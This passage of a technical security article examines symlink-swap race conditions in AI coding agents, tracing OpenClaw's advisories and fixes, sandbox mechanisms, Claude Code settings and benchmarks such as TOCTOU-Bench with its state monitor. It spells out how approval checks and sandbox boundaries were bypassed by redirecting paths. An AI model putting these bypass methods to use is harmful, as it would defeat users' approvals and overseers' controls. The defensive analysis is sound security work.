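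Writing in place avoids these problems, but a crash can leave the file half written, and the new text appears under every hard link to the file. For example, pnpm often hard-links package files from a store that several projects share, so an in-place edit under `node_modules` can change a dependency in a project Ana hasn't opened. An agent could reasonably write in place only if the file has a single name and metadata the agent can't copy.

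The extra time should rarely matter for an agent. Neil warns that `os.Root` can be much slower than ordinary file functions on paths with many directories, because it opens each one separately. That matters for a program that opens thousands of files. But a single edit to a file eight directories deep needs only about eight more system calls, which take little time compared with the several seconds the agent has usually just waited for the model.

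Portability takes more work, because an agent that supports Linux, macOS and Windows needs code for each system and tests that change the path at every step. The three `os.Root` flaws of 2026 arose in code written specifically to prevent path escapes, which is a good reason to use a maintained library and keep it up to date.

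## How one open-source agent repaired its approvals and writes

OpenClaw is an open-source personal AI assistant available through chat services such as Discord. Like a coding agent, it runs commands and edits files, partly through its `apply_patch` tool, so it has the same problem when a path changes between an approval and its use. Its maintainers publish their code changes along with their security advisories, so anyone can compare the program before and after a repair. Closed products rarely allow this comparison. For example, Claude Code's release notes did not show whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw that CodeAnt AI found.

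The 2026 repairs began in February with command approvals. OpenClaw's version numbers are based on dates, so 2026.2.25 is from late February. Identifiers starting with GHSA are GitHub's advisory numbers.

### Approving a command in a directory that can change

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, can send an approved command to a paired computer, called a node host. The approval includes the command's working directory, which determines where its relative paths lead.

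Suppose Ana approves `npm test` in `/home/ana/shop/current`, where `current` links to `releases/41`. In version 2026.2.24, the gateway checked the directory's path as text, and the node host resolved it only when it ran the command. If a script pointed `current` at another directory after Ana's approval, that directory's tests would run instead. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25474 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), which covers this flaw (GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc), version 2026.2.25 refuses a working directory that is a symlink and resolves the path of the program it is about to run.

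The new refusal did not cover links higher in the path. If Ana had approved the tests in `current/api`, `api` would be an ordinary directory, but a script could still redirect the command by changing `current`. GCVE's *OpenClaw: Node system.run approval bypass* (2026) describes this second flaw, GHSA-f7ww-2725-qvw2, and its repair in version 2026.2.26. OpenClaw now prepares a fixed plan at approval time, with the canonical working directory, the exact arguments, and the agent and session that made the request. It uses the plan's values when it stores and forwards the approval. It also refuses to build a plan if the path includes a parent link that another process could change.

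The plan's canonical path would stay the same even if another ordinary directory had taken the same name. The maintainers later added a re-check of the directory's identity. According to OpenClaw's changelog, this check happens immediately before the program forwards or runs the command. The program denies the command if the directory has changed. Like any re-check, it leaves a short interval before the command starts.

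GitLab notes that before version 2026.3.8, someone could also get a script approved, edit it and have the new version run under the old approval, without using a symlink. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the program now makes a "best-effort" attempt to tie such an approval to one local file, and denies the run if that file changes. If the script loads a second file, a change to that file can still go unnoticed, which is the problem Hossen measured in public repositories.

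### Why `writeFileWithinRoot` emptied files it refused to write

OpenClaw's function `writeFileWithinRoot` takes a root directory, a relative path and text, and should write only below that root. Up to version 2026.2.26, it opened the file, checked the open handle, and wrote through the same handle if the check passed. This is close to the procedure recommended earlier, but the function could still damage files outside the root.

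The damage happened when the function opened the file, because it used the `O_TRUNC` flag, which empties an existing file, and created the file if it was missing. If `build` had become a link to Ana's archive, the function would have emptied the old report before returning an error. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25136 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) lists both effects under GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c.

The repair in version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden root-scoped writes against symlink races*, changes the order:

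1. Open an existing file for writing without emptying it.
2. If the file is missing, create it in exclusive mode.
3. Compare the open file's identity with that of the file the path now leads to, and confirm that the resolved path is below the root.
4. If the file existed before, empty it through the handle.
5. Write the new text through the handle.

An existing file outside the root now keeps its contents when the function refuses a write, because the check happens before the function changes the file. One of the regression tests confirms this with a file of 4,096 characters.

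A missing file is harder to protect because the function can't get a handle to it until it exists. The function has to create the file first and delete it if the check fails. Exclusive mode makes the creation fail if the file already exists. Without it, the cleanup could delete another program's file.

The cleanup has limits too. It deletes the file by path name, so the operating system looks the path up again. In the 2026.3.1 code, the function gets that path partway through the checks, so if an earlier check fails, the empty file stays where it is. The function also ignores deletion errors. A writer that holds a verified handle on the parent directory avoids most of these problems, because the handle identifies where the new file will go before the writer creates it. However, OpenClaw runs on Node.js, which has no `openat` for creating a file relative to that handle.

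The check also compares the file with the root, not with an approval, so it accepts a redirect to another directory inside the workspace.

### A later change that checked after writing

Writing a file in place can leave it half-written after a crash. To prevent this, OpenClaw's follow-up commit *fix: harden fs-safe write boundary checks* changed `writeFileWithinRoot` to write a temporary file in the same directory and then rename it over the target. If the rename fails, the target keeps its old contents.

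The function verified the target, closed the handle, created the temporary file, and renamed it by path name, which reopened a gap that the previous repair had closed. The commit added a second check after the rename. This check opened the target again, compared its identity with the temporary file's, and rejected hard links and locations outside the root. If the check failed, the function logged a security warning and returned an error but did not undo the write. In one of the commit's tests, a hard link appears after the rename, the function returns an error, and the new text stays on disk.

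The table shows what could remain outside the root after `writeFileWithinRoot` returned an error.

| Version of the function | A file already existed there | No file existed there |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.26 and earlier | The file is empty | A new empty file remains |
| 2026.3.1 | The file is unchanged | The function usually deletes the file it created |
| Follow-up, if only the check after the rename fails | The new text has replaced the old | The new text remains |

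In several of these cases, a caller would be wrong to treat an error as proof that nothing changed. An agent should tell the user when a refused write may have left something behind, and where.

### Other operations that bypassed the safe write

OpenClaw had the safer way of writing files by version 2026.3.1, but other parts of the program still opened paths by name. The next release repaired two of them. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw: Unified root-bound write hardening* (2026), files saved by the assistant's browser could end up outside their intended directory. The fix for this flaw, GHSA-3pxq-f3cp-jmxp, gave browser output the same handle-verified writes as related code that installs software and skills. According to the changelog, the old browser code did a check and then a rename, much like the sequence that `writeFileWithinRoot` was about to adopt.

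The code that unpacks ZIP archives had a similar flaw. It checked each output path, then opened and emptied the destination in a separate step (OpenClaw, 2026). Version 2026.3.2 ties the write to the open file and uses the shared verification code.

The sandbox came next. When OpenClaw's agent works in a container, a component called the file bridge writes files there on its behalf. The bridge wrote the text to a temporary file beside the target, checked the target again, and moved the temporary file into place. Both file operations had a flaw:

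- The bridge created the temporary file before the second check. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27155 · Npm · Openclaw* notes that the check protected only the final rename.
- The final move used the original path after the second check. This is CVE-2026-32977, and OSV's *OpenClaw: Sandbox writeFile commit could race outside the validated path* (2026) explains that earlier work had already anchored the remove, rename and mkdir operations to a verified directory but had not fully covered writes.

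Code in the container could redirect the write outside the approved directory, but only to places visible inside the container. Version 2026.3.11 fixed both flaws. OpenClaw's *fix(sandbox): pin fs-bridge staged writes* replaces the shell commands with a short Python program, because Python has the directory-relative calls that Node.js lacks. The program starts at the root of the mounted workspace and uses handles to open directories, create the temporary file and rename it, as in the procedure described earlier. If something fails, it also deletes the temporary file through the parent directory's handle, so it doesn't have to look up the directory again.

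According to OSV, OpenClaw's `apply_patch` tool did not apply the workspace check that the other file tools applied to sandbox paths before version 2026.2.23. Exploiting that flaw did not require a race, and it affected only an experimental, opt-in configuration. Later, OpenClaw's *Tools: revalidate workspace-only patch targets* added a check immediately before the tool deleted a file or created a directory. The tool then passed the path to the standard Node.js function, which looked it up again. If a directory was swapped between the two lookups, the tool could delete a file of the same name elsewhere.

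A new report, GHSA-rm5c-4rmf-vvhw, led to another repair in version 2026.3.31. In OSV's *OpenClaw: Sandbox file operations use check-then-act* (2026), the maintainers accept that the delete and mkdir operations in `apply_patch` were still vulnerable but say the report overstated the problem by including other edits. The later CVE record, OSV's *Time-of-Check-Time-of-Use (TOCTOU) Vulnerability in Sandbox File Operations* (2026), less precisely lists "apply_patch, remove, and mkdir operations", which could suggest that every patch was affected.

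Reading files had the same weakness. Averlon's *OpenClaw: Sandbox escape via TOCTOU race in remote FS bridge readFile* describes how a bridge to remote sandboxes checked a path and then read the file in a separate operation, also until version 2026.3.31. A redirected read can put a private file's contents into the model's context, even though it changes nothing on disk.

In April, the maintainers repaired another bridge, which connects OpenClaw to a sandbox system called OpenShell. The bridge writes to a local directory and then copies the changes to a remote sandbox. A symlink swap during the local write could send the text outside that directory. Version 2026.4.22 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-44112. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw: OpenShell FS bridge writes stay pinned to the sandbox mount root*, the bridge now checks the canonical target, rejects unsafe links in the parent directories and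 at the final name, and writes through the shared helpers. The same release repaired OpenShell reads. According to OSV (2026), if the system can't report an open file's path, the bridge checks each ancestor directory instead.

Reports continued after May. Snyk's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition Affecting openclaw package* (2026) lists CVE-2026-53831, which became public on June 12 and has a fix in version 2026.5.18. VulnCheck's *Symlink Following via Mirror Sync* describes a flaw in file syncing with a remote copy. Before version 2026.6.9, symlinks in the remote copy's parent directories could bypass authorization checks.

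This list of advisories shows that repairing one function protects only the code that calls it. After finding a race in a write, developers need to search for every other operation that takes a path, including deletes, directory creation, archive extraction and temporary files. The number of advisories partly reflects how closely people were looking, since one outside researcher, credited as tdjackey, reported many of the flaws fixed in February and March. Closed agents may have similar flaws that nobody has published, so the list doesn't show that OpenClaw is less safe than they are.

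### Who can change the path

Each flaw requires someone to change a path on the machine at the right time, but the access this takes varies.

| Flaw | Fixed in | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory is a link (GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc) | 2026.2.25 | Permission to change the link on the node host |
| Link above the working directory (GHSA-f7ww-2725-qvw2) | 2026.2.26 | Permission to change the parent link on the node host |
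| `writeFileWithinRoot` (GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c) | 2026.3.1 | Control of a link in the requested path |
| Browser output (GHSA-3pxq-f3cp-jmxp) | 2026.3.2 | Local access with limited rights |
| Final move in the sandbox (CVE-2026-32977) | 2026.3.11 | Code running in the sandbox |
| Delete and mkdir in `apply_patch` (GHSA-rm5c-4rmf-vvhw) | 2026.3.31 | Local access with limited rights |
| OpenShell writes (CVE-2026-44112) | 2026.4.22 | Ability to swap a link during the write |

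Severity ratings for the same flaw often differ on what access an attacker needs. Positive Technologies scores the `writeFileWithinRoot` flaw 8.7 (high) under CVSS 4.0, and GitLab's *OpenClaw's TOCTOU symlink race in writeFileWithinRoot* (2026) gives it 7.5 (high) under CVSS 3.1. Both scores are for an attacker on the network who needs no account. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125110 Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition in OpenClaw* (2026) rates the risk as low and describes the attacker as a local user.

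Ratings of the approval flaws are split in the same way. Positive Technologies rates the first flaw 5.9 (medium), assuming a difficult attack by someone with local access. GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approval TOCTOU via mutable symlink cwd target on node host* (2026) rates it 7.5 (high), assuming an easy attack over the network. GitHub's high rating for the parent-symlink flaw also assumes a network attacker. VulnCheck's *Approval Bypass via Parent Symlink Current Working Directory Rebind* rates that flaw 6.9 (medium), assuming local access.

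Local access is the more convincing assumption for all of these. A remote attacker would first need a way to change directory entries on the machine, perhaps by getting the assistant to run a command, and the advisories for `writeFileWithinRoot` and the parent link describe no such route. For OpenShell, the sources disagree about the overall rating. The maintainers rate the flaw high in OpenClaw's *OpenShell FS bridge writes stay pinned to the sandbox mount root* (2026), while Corgea lists it as 5.3 (medium). VulnCheck's *Symlink Swap Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge Writes* gives it 6.0 (medium), assuming a network attacker who already has some privileges and an attack that is difficult to carry out.

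The access column is more informative for users than the scores. In the advisory for the first approval flaw, the maintainers treat the integrity of an approval as a security boundary, though they don't promise to protect hostile users who share a gateway from each other.

### Moving the protection into a library

The maintainers eventually moved the shared code into a library called `fs-safe`. Like Go's `os.Root`, it keeps a program's file operations below one trusted directory. According to OpenClaw's introduction to the library, every part of a program can use the same protection without reimplementing it. Some methods, such as the one that reports whether a file exists, still can't protect what the caller does next.

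The protection also depends on the installation. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* described the library's Python helper as optional and off by default. The maintainers have since removed that helper. According to the current version, small compiled helpers for Linux, macOS and Windows supply the calls that Node.js lacks, including `openat2` on Linux.

In the default `auto` mode, OpenClaw uses a compiled helper if it can load one. Otherwise, many operations fall back on JavaScript code that still checks identities but leaves wider gaps. Two installations of the same version can therefore offer different protection. The `require` mode refuses an operation when the platform lacks the necessary call. For example, it won't delete a directory tree on Linux without `openat2`. `require` is the safer choice for a user who depends on this protection, though some operations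 may stop working.

The documentation warns that an identity check can still fail after a move has taken effect. It describes `fs-safe` as protection for trusted code that receives untrusted paths, and advises against relying on it alone when another local user is hostile. In that case, the maintainers recommend a sandbox, or separate gateways under different operating-system accounts or on different machines.

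## Isolating the agent's file access

Re-checks and open handles protect a write only if the agent uses them correctly. OpenClaw needed repeated fixes because some operations still opened paths by name. Isolation limits the damage from such mistakes. The operating system can restrict the editor, the agent can keep other processes away from the path during a write, or the whole session can run on a copy of the files that Ana can discard.

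### Putting the editor behind the kernel's restrictions

Suppose Ana's build script runs in a sandbox that lets it write only below `/home/ana/shop`. The script can't write to her archive, but the host-side writer can, so the redirect works. If the writer had the same limit, the kernel would follow the link at `build`, reach the report in the archive and refuse to open it for writing. The kernel checks the limit as it opens the file, so a swap has no gap to exploit between the check and the write.

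On Linux, a program without administrator rights can restrict itself with a kernel feature called Landlock. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that the program opens a directory and gives the kernel the resulting handle with a list of permitted actions. This rule applies to the directory itself, so a different directory that later takes its name gets no permission from it. A write succeeds only if the kernel finds a rule permitting it on the file or on a directory above it. No such rule covers the archive, so a write to it fails whatever path the writer used.

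Landlock protects less on older kernels. Versions 1 and 2 of its interface can't restrict truncation, so a program that truncates files by path name could still empty one outside the workspace. Before version 8, the restrictions cover only the thread that requests them and anything it starts afterwards. Node.js runs many file operations in a thread pool, so an agent that restricts itself after the pool has started could leave the pool unrestricted. A small launcher that restricts itself and then starts the agent avoids the problem. Salaün's list of filesystem rights also has none for changing a file's permissions, so a redirected permission change could succeed.

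A mount namespace gives a process its own set of mounted filesystems. Bubblewrap, which Claude Code's Linux sandbox uses, can create a namespace where the workspace is writable and the rest of the disk is read-only or missing. If a swapped symlink redirects a write to the archive, the write then normally fails. However, if the archive is missing from the namespace and the writing tool creates missing directories, it may create a new `/home/ana/archive` in the namespace's temporary storage. The real archive stays intact, but the agent reports success and the new text is lost when the namespace is removed.

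On macOS, a Seatbelt profile lists permitted or forbidden paths, and the kernel compares them with the file's resolved location. A profile must therefore name real locations, such as `/private/etc` instead of `/etc`. Anthropic says that when a denied path passes through a symlink, Claude Code's sandbox also denies the real location. Seatbelt didn't stop the redirected write in the CodeAnt AI tests, because Claude Code's editor ran outside the sandbox.

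A container combines a mount namespace with a separate root filesystem. If the agent runs inside one, a symlink to `/home/ana/archive` resolves to that path in the container, where the archive exists only if someone has mounted it.

| Mechanism | What decides whether the write succeeds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock | A rule on the file or a directory above it | Older kernels restrict fewer operations |
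| Mount namespace | Whether the target is present and writable in the process's own view | A second writable mount can expose the same files |
| Seatbelt | Whether the profile permits the resolved path | The profile has to name real locations |
| Container | Whether the target is in the container and writable | Writable host directories remain exposed |

All four mechanisms restrict access by directory, which is coarser than approval for a single file. If `build` becomes a link to `.git/hooks`, a write through it stays inside the workspace, so the kernel may allow it. An agent could narrow this access by starting a helper process for each edit and letting it write only below the approved parent directory. Landlock suits this design because its rules take directory handles, and the agent may already hold one for that parent directory. Each edit needs a new helper because a process can't remove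 a Landlock restriction after applying it.

Running the whole agent inside one boundary, such as a container, is simpler. Commands and the editor then have the same file access, so a symlink swap gives a hostile command no access it didn't already have. But an edit prompt no longer protects workspace files from the project's code, because a test script can change them without a prompt. Adding the Bash sandbox inside the container restores that protection but brings back the confused deputy problem there. In an unprivileged container, the sandbox needs the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting, which Anthropic says considerably weakens it.

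### Why `protected_symlinks` doesn't cover a workspace

The Linux setting `fs.protected_symlinks` guards against long-known symlink attacks in `/tmp`. That directory is world-writable, so every user can create files in it, and sticky, so users can normally delete only their own files. When the setting is on, the kernel follows a symlink in a sticky, world-writable directory only if the link belongs to the user following it or to the directory's owner.

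Ana's workspace is in her home directory, which is normally neither sticky nor world-writable, so the setting doesn't apply. Moving the workspace to `/tmp` wouldn't help, because sandboxed commands usually run under Ana's account and any link they create belongs to the same user as the host-side writer. The kernel also checks only a link at the end of a path, and `build` comes earlier in the report's path.

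### Pausing other processes during a write

The agent can also prevent a swap by pausing every process that could make one. After pausing them, it resolves the path again, compares the result with what was approved, writes the file if they match, and lets the processes continue. The comparison detects any swap made before the pause, and a paused process can't make another. The pause has to come first because a swap could otherwise happen between resolving the path and pausing.

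The pause only needs to last the few milliseconds that the re-check and the write take, which most development servers would tolerate. It doesn't need to cover the time Ana spends reading the prompt.

The hard part is finding all the processes. On Unix, an agent can send a stop signal to a group of processes, but a process can leave its group. The signal also doesn't take effect immediately, so the agent has to wait until the operating system reports that each process has stopped. Linux control groups are more reliable because they normally include every process that their members start, and the kernel can freeze the whole group. macOS has no direct equivalent, so an agent there has to search the process list while new processes may be starting.

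Even a complete pause covers only the processes the agent started. Ana's editor, a file-syncing service or a second agent session can still change paths in the workspace. A sandboxed command might also have sent an unsandboxed service a request that completes during the pause.

Waiting for commands to finish before editing is simpler, but a command can keep running after the step that started it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's background subagents (helper agents that work alongside the main conversation) have moved shell commands to the background after three minutes since November 2026. Messaging a subagent can also move its current command to the background without stopping it. So Ana can't assume a command has ended just because the agent has started an edit.

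### Giving commands their own copy

The agent can run commands in a separate copy of the workspace instead of pausing them. Suppose the editor works in `/home/ana/shop` and the project's code can write only to `/home/ana/shop-run`. A build script can then replace any directory in its copy without affecting a path the editor uses.

The commands still need the editor's changes. If a host-side program copies each changed file into `shop-run`, it writes into directories that a hostile command controls, and a symlink swap there can redirect the copy. The agent can avoid this by giving the sandbox read-only access to `shop` and having a process inside the sandbox fetch the changes. That process has only the sandbox's permissions, so a redirected copy can't reach the archive.

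Linux's OverlayFS can avoid copying the whole project. It shows commands a merged view of two directory trees and stores their changes in the upper tree, leaving the original files in the lower tree untouched. Linux doesn't define what the merged view shows if another program edits the lower tree while the overlay is in use, so the agent should mount it again after an edit. If the agent also uses Landlock, it needs a rule for the merged directory. Salaün notes that rules for the underlying trees don't apply there, although rules do carry over to a bind mount, which shows the same files in a second place.

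A linked Git worktree isolates commands less well than a full clone, which has its own `.git` directory, because commands run in the worktree can still write to much of the shared one. But when Git clones from a local path, it normally creates hard links to the original's stored objects, so a command that changed one of them in place would damage both repositories. The `--no-hardlinks` option makes Git copy the objects instead.

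Separate copies are also less convenient. A package installation may update a lock file, and a formatter may rewrite source files. These changes stay in the commands' copy until someone brings them back.

### Applying a patch from a disposable copy

In the third approach, the editor and the commands both work on a disposable copy of Ana's project. At the end, she reviews a patch, a text description of the changes, and applies it to the real project. A swap during the session can damage only the copy and whatever else its environment can write to.

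Applying the patch is another write after an approval, so it is exposed to the same symlink swap if untrusted code is running in the real workspace. Code that has run only in the disposable copy can't swap a directory in the real workspace. But if Ana has the project's development server running there, its code could replace `build` with a symlink after she reviews the patch. By default, `git apply` refuses to write outside the repository or through a symlink, but it checks the paths before it starts writing, so a swap between the check and the write can still redirect the patch.

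The patch can also change between review and use. If commands are still running in the copy while Ana reads a diff, a patch generated later may differ from what she read. She should stop the commands first, save the patch outside the copy, and apply the same file she reviewed. Git provides some protection against changes in the real project because it normally rejects a patch if the lines around an edit no longer match, but this check covers only part of the file.

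Copying finished files back from a container is riskier than applying a patch. A link to a private file in the user's home directory may be broken inside the container, but a program on the host that opens the copied link may follow it to the real file. OpenClaw's file syncing had a flaw of this general kind.

Running Git on the host inside an untrusted copy is risky because, as Anthropic warns, running Git in a new directory can execute that directory's hooks. Claude Code asks for permission before running a command that changes to another directory and runs Git there. Ana can instead generate the patch inside the container and treat it as text. A patch can create symlinks and scripts, so she has to check for those as well as changes to ordinary code.

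### What current products enforce

Claude Code has two kinds of control over writes. Its own code enforces some of them, and the operating system enforces others.

| Control | Enforced by | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Claude Code | Write, Edit and NotebookEdit |
| Check that an approved path still resolves to the same place | Claude Code | File tools, when they open the file |
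| Bash sandbox | Operating system | Shell commands and the processes they start |
| Container, virtual machine or sandbox runtime around Claude Code | Operating system or virtual machine | The whole Claude Code process |

The first setting, from October 30, 2026, requires version 2.1.314. According to Anthropic, it makes the three tools refuse paths outside the working directories, even in bypassPermissions mode. It also stops the tools from changing Claude Code's settings files inside the workspace, because an edit to one of those files could lift the block. It doesn't limit shell commands, MCP tools (which come from external tool servers) or the programs that hooks run. A repository can turn the setting on but can't cancel Ana's choice.

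This is useful against an ordinary mistake or a link already in place. Anthropic describes which paths the tools refuse but makes no promise about a path that changes during the operation. Only the second control in the table addresses a change after approval, and the CodeAnt AI researchers bypassed a check of that kind to write a file. Anthropic adds that Claude Code might not apply the new setting in a cloud session because the file tools there run in a container "that is itself the boundary."

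When the sandbox is on, the corresponding setting for reads, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, normally also makes the operating system deny sandboxed commands access to most of the home directory. The write setting adds no equivalent restriction on sandboxed commands.

The sandbox stops commands from writing to some files inside the workspace. Anthropic's list includes Claude Code's settings, `.mcp.json`, shell startup files, editor settings and Git hooks. Write permissions cannot override this protection. If a symlink replaces a protected settings file mid-session, the sandbox also protects the symlink's target, but only from the next command onwards, and a command already running keeps its earlier limits.

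To restrict the editor too, Anthropic recommends running Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime is the open-source package that the Bash sandbox uses, and it can restrict the whole process with Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

Other agents draw the boundary in different places:

- Codewhale wraps shell commands in a Seatbelt profile on macOS. Codewhale's *Sandbox threat model* says the profile can allow writes to the workspace and to certain runtime and cache directories. If Seatbelt isn't available, Codewhale reports that there is no sandbox and runs the command anyway. On Linux, the user has to turn on bubblewrap with `prefer_bwrap = true`.
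- Zed restricts its terminal and fetch tools but leaves its edit tool outside the sandbox, much as Claude Code does.
- OpenClaw can write files inside a container through its file bridge. When that bridge had a race, a redirected write could reach only places visible in the container.

OpenClaw's arrangement is the best of these at containing a swap, because the container still limited the damage when the path check failed. The Codewhale and Zed sandboxes limit what a command can do directly, but neither vendor's description gives reason to expect that its sandbox protects against a redirected edit.

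### What isolation leaves exposed

A workspace contains files that other programs will run later, such as build scripts, test configuration and continuous-integration files. An agent usually needs permission to change them because they are ordinary project files. If Ana mounts her real project in a container, a hostile command run there may add a Git hook. The next time Ana commits from the host, Git runs the hook outside the container, with her full permissions.

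The list of writable directories tends to grow as tools need more access. In Claude Code, `sandbox.filesystem.allowWrite` lets sandboxed commands write to additional directories, and Anthropic says an `Edit` allow rule has the same effect. If a user adds such a rule so that the editor can update `~/notes`, every sandboxed command can write there too.

Shared mounts can undo a container's protection. A package cache shared with the host lets a command change dependencies that other projects use. Access to Docker's control socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, is more serious because, as Anthropic warns, it effectively gives access to the host. Filesystem isolation also needs network isolation. Without it, Anthropic notes, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys.

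Restricting an agent's file access breaks some normal work. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't run, and the test tool Jest needs its `--no-watchman` option. `git checkout` can fail when it has to replace a protected file, such as an editor setting. The new write block also removes Claude Code's tools for entering and leaving worktrees.

Users often respond to such failures by letting a command run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's `excludedCommands` setting does this for chosen commands, which then run with Ana's full access. If one of them runs a script from the workspace, the agent can edit that script to control what runs outside the sandbox. Adding one directory to the write list usually exposes less than excluding a whole tool.

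### Working with an untrusted repository today

The strongest practical protection is to keep the whole session away from anything valuable:

1. Create a virtual machine or container with its own clone of the repository. Leave out the home directory, SSH keys, Docker's socket and any writable package cache.
2. Run the agent itself there, including its editor, hooks and tool servers. The agent needs a credential for the model, which the project's code may be able to read, so use one that is easy to revoke and limit network access.
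3. When the work is done, stop every process in the environment and export a patch.
4. Review the patch for symlinks, scripts and changes to build or editor configuration. Apply it to a clean checkout where none of the project's code is running.
5. Run the changed project in the isolated environment, since reviewing a patch doesn't make the rest of the repository safe.

A virtual machine is the better choice for code that may be hostile, because a container shares the host's kernel.

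If Ana has to run Claude Code directly on her computer, she can put these settings in a file outside the repository and pass it with `--settings`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories": true
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

`failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and the last setting prevents the model from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that from version 2.1.285, disabling the retry in a file passed on the command line also makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that would loosen the sandbox. The same line in Ana's ordinary user settings doesn't have that effect.

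Before trusting the repository, she should also read its hooks and tool servers, because Claude Code runs them outside the sandbox. For non-interactive runs, Anthropic suggests `--setting-sources user`, which makes Claude Code skip the project's settings files and `.mcp.json`.

These settings still leave the editor outside the sandbox. Ana can reduce the risk of a swap by stopping development servers, file watchers and background commands before she approves an edit. On Windows, the Bash sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. If she runs Claude Code natively with this settings file, it will exit at startup.

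## How the gap is measured and tested

An agent's developers can test whether it handles paths badly. Most published measurements concern agents that send messages or click on web pages, but a method from container software lets developers test file writes without depending on luck.

### TOCTOU-Bench and its three defences

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes itself as the first study of TOCTOU flaws in language-model agents. It examines the time between two tool calls, when an agent has read something with one call and is deciding what to do with the next.

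TOCTOU-Bench is drawn from AgentDojo, a framework that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office-workspace tasks. It excludes AgentDojo's prompt-injection tasks and any task with fewer than two tool calls, which leaves 66 of 97 tasks. The reference sequence of calls for each task was read, and the task was labelled vulnerable if a later call assumed that something read earlier had stayed the same. This gave 56 vulnerable tasks. The label means that a harmful change is possible, but no such changes were made in the experiments to see what the agent would do.

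With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model, they tested three defences:

- **Prompt rewriting** rewords the user's request before the agent plans. "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe plan became vulnerable. The researchers suggest that the original requests were so explicit that they left little choice of tools.
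- **State monitoring** compares the agent's calls with a list of risky pairs, which GPT-4o compiled from the tool descriptions. The monitor halts the agent when it finds a match. It detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned itself.
- **Tool fusing** replaces a risky pair with one tool that makes both calls, so the model doesn't have to think in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average interval from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

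With all three defences, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent carried out) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

These last figures are hard to reconcile with the 53 vulnerable plans that remained after rewriting, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 12% may count only what the monitor flagged, since a monitor that catches 14% of 55 vulnerable plans flags about eight, and eight of 66 tasks is 12%. If so, the drop to 8%, or about five tasks, is little evidence of what happened to the vulnerabilities the monitor missed.

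In one log of a fused call, the agent lists the Slack channels, reads their messages and chooses where to reply. The system substitutes the fused tool only when the agent then proposes the reply, so the 0.07 seconds doesn't include the time since the model read the messages. Repeating a read just before the action helps only if the tool compares the new result with the old one, and the logs show no such comparison.

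### Why the results don't carry over to file edits

None of the tasks involves a swap in a file system. Ana's edit to `build/report.txt` wouldn't qualify for the benchmark, because the model requests it with a single tool call. The permission check, the prompt and the write all happen while the agent handles that call. A monitor that flags risky pairs of calls would have no pair to flag, and rewording Ana's request wouldn't change how the writer opens the file.

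Combining two tools into one doesn't solve the problem if the combined tool checks `build/report.txt` by name and then opens it by name. The kernel still looks up the path twice, and another process can replace `build` with a symlink between the two lookups.

The fused interval of 0.07 seconds is long for a file operation. In *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, Naeem and Henry (2026) studied a 2021 flaw in runc, a program that starts Linux containers. The median gap between runc's check and its use of the path was at most 28 microseconds, about 2,500 times shorter, yet a known attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 attempts.

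### Counting wrong actions

Later studies cite TOCTOU-Bench but measure outcomes instead of risky plans. Jiang and colleagues counted how often browser agents did the wrong thing, such as buying a ticket for $700 after being told to pay at most $600. They used five real websites and nine test pages that changed on a fixed schedule, and had a rule for judging each result. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change.

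A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. Checking the page just before each action prevented every failure in ten runs of each case. When the researchers timed page changes to fall in the short gap between the check and the action, they got two failures in one set of 1,000 trials and three in another. The original 140 runs could easily have missed a failure that rare.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, forced a change between an agent's check and its write to a database, so the timing was not left to chance. Checking and then writing unconditionally led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of decisions, the same share as writing without any check. A file re-check would likewise give no protection if every swap came after the comparison.

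A guard that stopped the write whenever the record's version number had changed blocked 80% of the writes that were still safe. A guard that checked only the facts the action depended on blocked none of these, but it missed all five hazards outside its rules. The version guard was reliable only if the program itself had recorded the version number. When the guard used the number in the model's request instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

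### How much research there is

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers into 17 categories. Only two papers are in the TOCTOU category, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues, and neither tests symlink swaps.

That count is a minimum. Rashidi searched a preprint server and the web for terms such as "sandbox", "coding agent" and "TOCTOU", adding new terms as results came in. The published list of terms doesn't include "symlink" or "race condition". Rashidi also assigned each paper only one category, so a sandboxing paper that discusses races would count only under sandboxing. Rashidi acknowledges that the search wasn't exhaustive, and it missed at least *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (April 2026), a study of timing attacks on agents that operate a desktop.

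Even if the true number is several times higher, academic work on this class of flaw would still be a small part of the field. Developers can learn more about symlink swaps from security advisories, which the survey doesn't count as papers.

### Why a test with random timing can pass on faulty code

A simple test for a symlink swap would repeatedly replace `build` with a symlink while the agent makes edits, then look for changes outside the workspace. Any such change shows the code is faulty. Finding none doesn't show the code is safe, because every swap may have come too early or too late.

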